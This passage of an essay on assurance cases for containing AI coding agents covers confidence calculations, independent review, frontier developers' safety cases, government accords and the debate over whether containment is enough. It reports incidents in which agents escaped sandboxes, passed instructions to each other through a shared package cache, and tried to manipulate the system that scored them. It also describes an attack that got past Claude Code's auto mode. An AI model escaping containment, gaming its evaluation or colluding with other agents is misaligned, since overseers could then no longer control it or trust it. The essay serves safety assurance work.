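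A model's failure to find a defeater is much weaker evidence than a defeater it does find, especially if the harness is supposed to contain that same model. The top claim has to hold whatever that model does, even if it notices a gap and does not report it. A supplier citing an unsuccessful search in its case should therefore use a different model or human reviewers, and show that they usually find the kind of gap being searched for.

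### Reviewers who did not write the case

Hawkins wants authors to challenge their own work throughout, but also considers independent review crucial. People who did not write the case may know of contrary evidence from other projects, and can more easily notice an assumption the author takes for granted. The reviewers could come from another part of the company or from outside it.

Independent reviewers are not necessarily sceptical. In the mailing-list debate, one participant described Leveson's view that safety cases lead regulators to adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence. Ladkin, in *The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), responded by asking why the same problem was not widespread among the engineers who approve designs for civil aircraft. His challenge is fair because aviation authorities let some of these engineers approve their own employers' work. However, civil aviation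 has many other protections, so we cannot judge from its safety record how well these engineers resist bias.

An independent reviewer can also raise the right doubt and still accept a bad answer, as the assessor of the Cambrian Coast signalling did. In eliminative argumentation terms, the supplier's answer had an undermining defeater, because the reviewed design was not the current one.

Reviewers of the coding agent's case could reduce this risk by writing their own defeaters before they see the author's list or the test results, which would make them less likely to adopt the author's view of what could go wrong. The author can propose an answer to each defeater, but the person who raised it should decide whether to close it. The author has the strongest reason to finish the case, so someone else should judge how much weight an answer deserves, which is the step where Cheikes and colleagues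 found most of the bias.

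## How much confidence a case justifies

Suppose the company answers the last defeater about passwords on laptops, and independent reviewers are then 99% sure of each of the coding agent's twelve leaves. The top claim needs all twelve to be true, so the reviewers should be less than 99% sure of the whole. If their doubts are independent, their confidence in all twelve is:

0.99¹² ≈ 0.886

Reviewers who don't want to assume that the doubts are independent can add them up. With twelve doubts of 1% each, the total doubt is at most 12%, so confidence is at least 88%, however the doubts are related.

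These percentages measure how strongly the reviewers believe a claim, not how often the agent breaks out. The reviewers are unsure whether the sandbox has a gap. If it does, it may fail every day, and otherwise it will hold every day.

The calculation also leaves out the side-claim that the agent has only six routes to the outside. Evidence about unlisted routes is hard to get, so suppose the reviewers are only 80% sure of it. That 20% doubt is larger than the doubts about all twelve leaves combined, and it lowers confidence in the top claim to 71%. Raising every leaf from 99% to 99.9% would raise that to only 79%. Halving the doubt about the side-claim instead would raise it to 80%, so the supplier should probably spend its next month looking for a seventh route.

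Calculations like these tend to penalise detailed arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a case in which every claim rests on three sub-claims and a side-claim, with 99% confidence in each item at the bottom. Confidence in the top claim is 96% with one level of argument, 85% with two, 52% with three and 7% with four. A careful author who splits a claim into many small steps could therefore get a lower score than a careless one. Bloomfield and Rushby let reviewers raise the result when smaller steps are better justified, but they have no rule for choosing how much to raise it.

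### Bayesian networks and belief functions

A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked statements in which the probability of each statement depends on the ones that feed into it. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) describes a method by Hobbs and Lloyd that uses such a network. The user gives each piece of evidence a probability. For each step in the argument, the user then decides whether the claim needs all its supporting claims or only one, and how much a false supporting claim should lower belief in the claim. The user also sets the "leakage". For a claim that needs all its support, this is the chance that the claim is false even though all the support is true.

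In the coding agent's tree, one false leaf should reduce belief in the top claim to zero. Leakage can represent the possibility of a seventh route, and setting it to 20% gives 71% again. The network is more useful when leaves share a cause. Leaves 1 to 4, for example, all depend on the kernel. If the 1% doubt about each of them is entirely doubt about the kernel, the network counts that doubt once instead of four times, and confidence that all twelve leaves are true rises from 88.6% to 91.4%.

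A single probability can hide the difference between no evidence and conflicting evidence. Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster began in 1967 and Glenn Shafer extended in 1976, distinguishes the two by leaving some belief uncommitted. According to *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015), people often justify using the theory by saying that probability doesn't distinguish lack of knowledge from chance.

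Suppose the reviewers' belief in the side-claim is 0.8. The other 0.2 could be uncertainty, because nobody has searched very hard for other routes, or disbelief, because a tester saw a file change that no known route explains. If belief in each leaf is 0.99 and the rest is uncertainty, multiplying gives:

| The other 0.2 on the side-claim | Belief in the top claim | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
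| Uncertainty | 0.71 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Disbelief | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

Belief is the same in both rows, but the company should respond to them differently. If it is only uncertain, it needs a better search. If a tester saw something, it needs to find out what happened before running the agent again.

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses subjective logic, a related theory, to calculate these values from test results. With *r* favourable and *s* unfavourable observations, it usually sets belief to *r*/(*r*+*s*+2), disbelief to *s*/(*r*+*s*+2) and uncertainty to 2/(*r*+*s*+2). Five hundred refused requests would give a belief of 0.996. The formula does not account for how hard the requests were to refuse, so the paper requires a separate opinion about the step from evidence to claim, where a reviewer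 can record that the test was too easy.

They also offer two ways to treat an assumption. The author can leave the claim conditional, as in "the agent is contained if the registry only supplies packages", or combine confidence in the claim with confidence in the assumption. If the reviewers are 95% sure about the registry, and containment fails without it, the 71% confidence falls to 67%. The author then marks the assumption as used so that nobody deducts the same doubt again higher up in the case.

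### Soundness before probability

In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby attach probabilities only after the argument has passed a logical check. Reviewers first confirm that each step is valid, that the evidence under each leaf is strong enough to accept, and that no defeater is still open. If the case passes, they then multiply the probabilities or add up the doubts.

Even then, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend these figures mainly for less critical systems and for judging the doubts that remain. They advise suppliers who want to claim a particular failure rate to state it in the top claim and argue for it directly. Engineers can test a claim such as "the proxy forwards fewer than one forbidden request in a million", which they can't do with a summary of opinions such as "we are 88% confident in the proxy".

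### How the calculations went wrong

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed twelve ways of calculating confidence. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or something similar, and one used weighted averages. Most of the proposals offered little evidence beyond a worked example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could, then changed them to see whether the answers stayed plausible.

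They found implausible results for nine of the twelve. Two of the other three had no example they could reproduce, and the third had one that didn't suit this kind of test. The table shows some of the changes they made. The first three rows concern a Dempster–Shafer method applied to a system with 21 hazards, and the last concerns a Bayesian one.

| Change to the example | Confidence before | Confidence after |
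|---|---|---|
| Add an operating history that counts strongly against safety | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Make the evidence about one hazard strongly unfavourable | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Keep that unfavourable evidence, but describe 19 other hazards as one | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Reduce trust in the completeness of the hazard list from 85% to 0.1% | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In the first two rows, plenty of good evidence hides a serious problem. The third row changes only how the analyst describes the hazards, not the system or the evidence. The last row is the most worrying for containment, because the completeness of a hazard list plays the same role as the side-claim about six routes. A reviewer who was almost certain that routes were missing could still report 86% confidence.

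Another method scored a hazard log partly on whether there was information about the competence of the people who wrote it. Graydon and Holloway imagined a log written by two engineers whose incompetence was thoroughly documented. It could still score very highly, because the method checked only that the information existed.

Only two of the twelve proposals had been tested on people. In an experiment with 31 master's students, one method's results differed from the students' own judgements by about one category on a five-point scale, which was about as much as the students' judgements varied when they repeated an assessment. But the researchers had used the same data to set up and test the method. Of 21 safety experts, 13 agreed that the other method would make assessments more accurate, but their favourable opinion does not show that it works.

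Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody should use these techniques to help decide whether to release a critical system until researchers have validated them. They suggest checking whether different people get similar results from the same argument, whether different but acceptable arguments about one system give similar results, and whether systems with lower scores later have more accidents. Consistent results alone would not validate a technique, because one that always gave "medium" would be perfectly consistent.

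Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples don't show how often the methods go wrong, and a method that fails in odd cases might still beat unaided judgement. They accept this, but reply that the method's supporters would have to demonstrate that it does. Until then, a precise figure may be worse than a rough opinion, because readers may trust it more than they should.

### Methods built to avoid these results

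Bloomfield and Rushby suspect the methods failed because they assessed the logic of a case and confidence in it at the same time. (They also say all the methods gave implausible results, which overstates what the review found.) Their own calculation would handle the incomplete hazard list sensibly, because if an argument needs a claim that reviewers think is 0.1% likely, confidence in the conclusion can't exceed 0.1%. They planned to try the review's examples once their software was ready.

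Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021) reran some of these examples in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*. Their method gives a conclusion no credit when a necessary premise is false, whereas earlier Bayesian methods could give it some. It calculates only a lower limit on belief. In their version of the example with twenty hazards, belief in safety starts at 0.56. It falls to about 0.06 if evidence for one hazard is missing, if new evidence shows that a hazard is too likely, or if the list of hazards is probably incomplete.

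These are much better answers, but they still depend on how analysts count hazards. With two hazards instead of twenty, belief starts at 0.81. Nešić and colleagues argue that a system with more imperfectly controlled hazards deserves less confidence. That is true if the extra eighteen are new dangers, but not if analysts have only divided an old one into smaller pieces. Nešić and colleagues also chose some of the input probabilities to match the earlier examples, so the test shows that the output moves in the right direction but not that 0.56 is the right number.

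Another objection is the time it takes to assess confidence. Diemert and Weber estimate that a case with about 350 nodes would take 14 hours with a Bayesian method, 26 hours with a Dempster–Shafer method and 13 hours with their own method, Certus. Certus lets people use nine verbal levels, from "reject" to "certain", instead of numbers. These estimates assume that software fills in most of the settings and that judging a piece of evidence takes five minutes on average. That may be long enough to check that someone signed a form, but judging whether an analysis of kernel code supports leaf 4 would take longer.

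Practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* pointed out that an analyst who calculates confidence in a case can still question how much confidence to have in the calculation, however much time they spend on it. They also found it hard to reassess confidence when an argument changed, and the argument for a harness would often change.

### Proof plus testing

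When one argument leaves too much doubt, engineers can add another for the same claim, making what they call a two-legged argument. For leaf 8, a supplier could prove that the proxy's code follows its policy and also test the proxy with thousands of requests. If each leg left a 12% doubt and the doubts were independent, the two legs together would leave a doubt of about 1.4%.

Littlewood and Wright (2007) used a Bayesian network to study this combination in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*. The claim was that a safety system fails less than once in a thousand demands. One leg was 4,602 tests without a failure, and it relied on an oracle, the person or program that decides whether each result is correct. The other leg was a proof that the system meets its specification. In one example, each leg alone left a doubt of 12%, and together they left 4.5%.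 This is a large improvement, but the remaining doubt is about three times what multiplying the two separate doubts would give.

The legs share a weakness, because an engineer who misunderstands what the system should do may write both a wrong specification and a wrong oracle. In another example with a strong link between the two, adding the proof reduced the doubt left by testing only from 7.4% to 6.2%. For the proxy, one person who believes that E permits any connection to the registry might write both the formal policy and the test script. A proxy that allowed uploads would then pass both the proof and the tests. The second leg would add more confidence if someone who had never seen the formal policy wrote the tests directly from E.

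Leaves that share a cause, like the four that depend on the kernel, are more likely to be true together, so sharing a cause raises confidence in a claim that needs all of them. But it makes a second leg less valuable, because the second leg is more likely to be wrong when the first is.

Littlewood and Wright also found that failure-free tests can reduce confidence. In one case, an expert began 99.6% sure of the claim, saw 17,921 tests without a failure, and ended up only 66.8% sure. The expert had expected a good but imperfect system to fail about seven times in that many tests. The perfect record suggested that the oracle was missing failures, and the expert's doubt about the oracle rose from 0.6% to 47%. If the oracle was faulty, the specification was more likely to be faulty too, and the system was then likely to be worse.

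In another case, successful testing raised confidence from 80% to 99.96%, and a successful proof then lowered it to 96.7%. The expert had been almost sure that the system contained some fault, so a proof that it had none made it more likely that the specification was wrong. The model's assumption that a proof against a wrong specification always succeeds strengthened this effect.

These experts' beliefs are extreme, and Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts would hold them, but the reasoning is familiar. If a supplier quickly proves the correctness of a proxy that everyone expected to be full of bugs, a reviewer should check the policy carefully before trusting the proof, as the proof about PocketFlow's empty list showed.

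Part of the problem disappears when the claim is that a system never fails, as in the coding agent's top claim. In Littlewood and Wright's model, tests without a failure can never reduce confidence in such a claim, with or without a proof. Littlewood and Wright don't show that adding a proof to the tests can never reduce that confidence.

### Numbers for frontier AI cases

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applied Assurance 2.0's calculations to part of a published template for arguing that a model adds no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. That part concerned whether a company could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. Reaching 95% confidence in it required about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components. With lower illustrative figures, such as 60% confidence that monitoring would detect every new attack within a day,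 multiplying the confidence levels gave 20% overall confidence, and adding up the doubts left zero.

To reach the same 95%, the coding agent's case would need about 99.6% confidence in each of the twelve leaves and in the side-claim. It's hard to see what evidence could justify that much confidence in the side-claim. A similar difficulty arose in the study with monitoring, because nobody can say how likely a company is to miss a kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

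The study tried a version of the Delphi method to make the input figures less dependent on one person's opinion. In this method, experts give estimates, consider each other's reasons and revise their estimates. The study used language models instead of experts, which makes the process easier to repeat and inspect, but several models trained on similar material may make the same mistake. The study found it difficult to produce credible numbers, though trying to produce them improved the case. It also suggests using the numbers to decide what to investigate next, starting with doubts that are probably justified and would take little effort to settle.

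A safety case may come without any assessment of confidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacks the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals against its developers' wishes. The case contained no analysis of how critical each claim was or how much confidence it needed. The review recommends that reviewers form their own view first, then ask developers for a confidence assessment, or at least for the parts the developers consider weakest. The second request seems more useful for now, because a customer learns more from a supplier that names the side-claim about routes as its weakest point than from one that reports "71%".

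### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

A manager who receives a score of 71% may not know that most of the doubt concerns escape routes nobody has found. People used to learn a great deal about a system by writing its assurance case, but a company can now have an AI model write much of it. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) warns that such documents can look coherent without anyone really understanding them. Drawing on the philosopher Catherine Elgin, he proposes assessing people's understanding alongside the case.

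Barrett and colleagues develop this into a procedure with two documents. The Understanding Basis explains why the available understanding is good enough for the decision. It covers whether the argument holds together, how firmly it rests on facts, which simplifications it uses, and whether it agrees with outside knowledge. In the Personal Understanding Statement, the decision-maker claims to understand enough to decide and must support that claim with evidence.

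The evidence concerns the decision, the reasons for framing it that way, the system in its surroundings and the argument for safety. The decision-maker should be able to explain, reason with, challenge and revise each of these, and predict what follows from it. For example, the person approving the coding agent might have to predict what would happen if the build server started using the agent's package cache. Understanding the case would let them answer that leaf 9 becomes false, which they could not tell from the score alone.

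Barrett and colleagues worked through their robotics scenario on paper and, as a result, changed the decision, the system and the safety argument. The method therefore did more than test reading comprehension. They also devised tests for decision-makers but had not yet tried them on any decision-makers, so nobody knows whether the tests are practical or whether people who pass them make better decisions.

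An assurance case can be false even if the person relying on it can explain it well. Before the incidents at Irregular, for example, a manager at Anthropic could have explained the argument for the evaluations well and still relied on the false premise about internet access.

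## How developers, reviewers and governments use such cases

The person who decides whether the coding agent may run seldom has time to check twelve leaves and all the evidence supporting them, so a reviewer checks them and recommends a decision. The reviewer could be someone from the customer's security team or an outside auditor.

### What the reviewer checks and decides

The reviewer needs the argument, the original evidence files, the register of assumptions, and the list of defeaters with the answer to each. They also need configuration C in a form that software can compare with a running machine.

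It makes sense for the reviewer to start with the top claim, because good evidence for the wrong claim is useless. If the company wants the agent to publish packages but E permits only downloads, the reviewer can return the case without opening the logs. The reviewer then checks each step of the argument. After that, the reviewer confirms that the evidence concerns the current version, repeats a sample of the tests, and uses any remaining time to look for a seventh route.

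| Decision | When it is appropriate | Example for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The evidence supports every leaf and side-claim, and no defeater is open | The agent runs in configuration C |
| Accept with conditions | The case holds for a narrower configuration | The agent runs, but the build server stays disconnected until leaf 9 has evidence |
| Reject | A claim is false or unsupported, and no known restriction would fix the case | Traffic left the machine without passing through the proxy, and nobody can explain how |

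A condition should restrict the agent now instead of requiring evidence later. A condition such as "Collect evidence for leaf 9 within three months" would let the agent run that long on an unsupported claim. Each condition needs an owner and a check, like any entry in the register.

Feakins and colleagues explain that in older industries a "risk owner", not the reviewer, decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. British safety law lets the owner stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. For example, a company might reasonably decide not to buy separate hardware for every agent just to close a slow timing channel. The reviewer should stay out of that decision to avoid having to review their own judgement later.

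### What access a review needs

A reviewer who has only documents can check definitions and reasoning, but checking whether a log is complete requires access to the machine that produced it. Reviewers need source code to check leaf 4 and access to the customer's build system to check leaf 9, and the supplier's own reviewers usually can't see that system.

A containment review needs less access to the model than a review of the model's behaviour, because the top claim already covers any action the model might take. The exception is adversarial testing, where reviewers who use a model to search for gaps need one at least as capable as the customer's, preferably without the safeguards that would make it refuse to attack.

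Reviewers with generous access may still have too little time to use it. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's premises investigating the Hugging Face incident. They had 1,300 transcripts of the models' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted. If all three had read for ten hours a day, they would have had about nine seconds for each message or file and no time for the transcripts.

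The researchers relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. Ajeya Cotra of METR told Axios that the researchers don't believe this agent deceived them but cannot confirm this. They also focused on 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs in May. The earlier weeks are at least as important for an assurance case, because the premises first proved false then and someone could have acted on it.

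A planned review can avoid some of these problems. If the supplier links every log to the lowest-level claim it supports, reviewers can choose which logs to read based on their importance to the argument.

### What frontier developers have promised and published

In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noted that two developers had made safety cases part of their plans for highly capable models. Anthropic had included "affirmative cases" in a sketch of its future policies. One of Google DeepMind's levels of protection required a safety case validated by a red team, a group that attacks a system to test it.

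Anthropic published three sketches of what parts of an assurance case might look like for a future model. One dealt with AI control, which uses monitoring and restrictions to stop even an uncooperative model from doing harm. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that one of its existing models would sabotage the company's work, and METR reviewed the report. Google DeepMind published its argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme.

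The sketches are hypothetical, and the arguments about real models rest largely on what those models can do or tend to do. No frontier developer appears to have published a structured argument that a named product is contained.

Anthropic's May 2026 account of how it contains Claude includes much of the material for an assurance case. It describes the boundary around each product and reports several failures. Willison, who often complains that sandbox products are poorly documented, called it a "fantastic overview". But it is an engineering article, so it doesn't state a top-level claim and trace it to evidence, and a customer would have to infer the assumptions from the text.

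The article also reports a decision that an assurance case could have supported. A year earlier, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, but such access is now routine. The company says that safeguards and training have made failures less likely, that the possible damage has grown, and that the benefits now justify the risk. A reviewer would want to know how much less likely failures have become, and how much of the improvement depends on the model behaving well.

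Developers have a good reason not to publish a complete case, because it lists its own weakest points, which would help an attacker and could end up in the next model's training data. AISI lets several parties with different expertise inspect sensitive work and then publishes the parts that are suitable. A harness supplier could similarly publish its top claim, E and the assumptions that customers must check, and show open defeaters only to reviewers.

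### Sketches, whole-system cases and templates

AISI judged in 2024 that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the time, because doing so would mean assuming the results of experiments that nobody had done. The institute instead proposed detailed sketches of parts of a case, because readers can find flaws in a detailed argument more easily than in a general one.

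A sketch of an assurance case might argue that a red team failed to break the system containing a model. The sketch would have to specify the environment, the controls and the limits on the red team, such as whether it could keep refining its attacks. AISI also wants evidence that the red team was capable and had good reason to try hard. Many of these details are guesses, so the sketch may not apply to other systems.

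Researchers at the University of York want a case to cover the whole system. In their 2025 BIG argument, short for "balanced, integrated and grounded", they treat the AI model as one part of a system that people use in a particular setting. They consider safety together with other concerns such as privacy and fairness, and build on established safety practice.

Feakins and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the BIG argument, object that most safety cases for frontier AI try to justify a model after developers have built it. They think the case should begin with the first design decisions and continue until the system goes out of use. They also object to splitting it into separate cases for stages such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another.

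For the coding agent, this approach would start when the supplier decides whether the agent needs a shell. Removing the shell would eliminate a hazard, which safety engineers try to do before they add controls. A sketch of the finished proxy could be excellent even if nobody had considered whether the agent needed a shell, and it could also leave out the build server.

Feakins and colleagues argue that if AI developers abandon the methods of older industries, they can no longer cite those industries' experience as a reason to use safety cases. That is a fair point, but the evidence that safety cases reduce harm in those industries is poor, so following their methods closely doesn't guarantee a good result either. The paper's example covers deceptive models and dangerous weapons knowledge, and takes its evidence from published research on many systems. The example illustrates the structure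 of a safety case but does not show that a developer could complete such a case for one product.

Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who took part in the OpenAI investigation, has criticised safety cases in general. Feakins and colleagues say he thinks they harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development, though this answers his criticism only if developers start the case early.

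Other researchers write templates, with standard claims and arguments that developers can adapt. Templates save work and can help authors notice hazards they would otherwise miss. But an author can fill in the blanks without thinking, and a flaw in the template will reappear in every case based on it. Feakins and colleagues found one published framework in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument to explain how the evidence supports it. They also warn against turning templates into fixed rules.

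AISI expected a combination of sketches and templates to work best. Templates probably suit containment better than they suit claims about a model's motives, because many harnesses share the same routes to the outside. A supplier could reuse most of the twelve leaves for another coding agent. The customer would still have to find the build servers and shared folders in its own installation, which is where a whole-system case helps most.

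### What governments require

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

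The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published dates agreed with the companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. All of this is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

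These commitments require controls and people to check them, but not an argument that the controls are sufficient. An auditor could therefore confirm that the sandbox, proxy and controller all work even if no one has asked whether the agent has another way out.

One commitment resembles a containment claim. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House saying that controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". But "unexpected" is much vaguer than E. OpenAI expected its agents to use the shared package service, and they reached each other through it. An auditor would have to ask the company to begin a top claim by writing down which systems and functions it expects each agent to use, and in which configuration.

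The Next Web reports that an earlier executive order, signed in June 2026, asks developers to voluntarily submit frontier models for government review 30 days before release, whereas a draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. Early access would give reviewers time to test a model, but it wouldn't require the developer to explain why the model's harness is safe.

The European Union comes closer to asking for an argument. Developers can follow its voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Those who sign the safety chapter agree to report on each of their most capable models, justifying in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and describing foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. The justification and conditions are close to an assurance case's argument and assumptions.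 However, the code doesn't require a notation or a breakdown into claims. It also concerns a model's risks to society, so a developer could comply without showing that any particular customer's coding agent is contained.

### Whether containment is enough

An auditor who judges a containment case to be good still has to decide whether it is enough to justify deployment. The 2026 incidents have led specialists to disagree about this.

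Some see the incidents mainly as failures of ordinary security. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek said that an openly available model from 2025 could probably have escaped in the same way, and that people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure. He had not tested this, but someone could by running an older model in a copy of the environment. If that model also escaped, it would show that the boundary was weak even against older models.

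In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) agree that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. They expect further investment in control to achieve more than further investment in alignment (training models to have acceptable goals). However, they don't consider control solved, and they are only "cautiously optimistic" that it can keep pace with more capable agents. Known controls also work only if companies install them, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

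The best reason to rely on containment is that engineers can examine a boundary more directly than a model's motives. Safeguards that depend on a model's judgement can also fail. In August 2026, according to Willison, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that got past Claude Code's auto mode about 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. Rehberger concluded that unattended agents need a sandbox, and Willison agreed. The attack is strong evidence that containment is necessary, but it does not show that containment is enough.

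Cotra, who helped investigate the OpenAI incident, says that only securing test environments is a "losing battle". A company can strengthen its sandbox, she says, but its agents will be much more capable in six months, and agents with the same motivations will look for the remaining holes. The agents she studied kept working together after they had found the test answers, to try to understand and manipulate the system that would score them.

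Proof can answer part of Cotra's objection, since a proven component doesn't become weaker as agents improve. But the coding agent's case also relies on an unproven Linux kernel and a list of escape routes that may be incomplete, and a more capable agent is more likely to find a flaw in either. Reducing an agent's desire to escape would therefore help even a company with good boundaries, though how much depends on whether the company can tell that the desire is gone.

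Even with better sandboxes, agents could still influence each other through the channels they share. Green points out in his September 2026 essay that, during training runs, agents in separate sandboxes used a package cache to leave each other instructions that changed what the recipients did. He asks readers to imagine personal agents doing the same through email, Slack or shared documents. A harmful instruction could then spread from agent to agent like a computer worm. Green notes that OpenAI's researchers have shown that models will pass on such instructions, but that nobody has yet seen this happen outside tests.

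Each agent in Green's example could stay within its own permitted set, because sending messages is part of its job. Treating all runs with shared storage as one agent works inside a single company, but not for thousands of personal agents with different owners, because nobody controls the whole group or is responsible for writing its assurance case.

A single agent can also do damage with access it legitimately has. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, gives the example of an agent that could call a gym's booking system and act on anyone's reservation. CoSAI treats limits on what an agent may do with a resource as separate from sandboxing and equally important. A containment case can include such limits in E if software can check them, as it easily could for the bookings.

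The dispute is partly about which systems people have in mind. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project's reply to an earlier article by Kapoor and Narayanan, rejects the idea that control without alignment is enough, but its argument concerns AI far more capable than people. Most companies face a smaller decision. If the worst the coding agent can do within E is ruin a copy of a repository, a strong containment case could reasonably be enough to justify running it. If the company ships the agent's code to hospitals, it also needs evidence about the code and the people who review it.

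Both sides want more outside pressure on developers. Cotra asks for common, uniformly enforced rules, while Kapoor and Narayanan want companies to be liable for what their agents do. Either change would give a developer a stronger reason to hire reviewers who are free to reject its assurance case.
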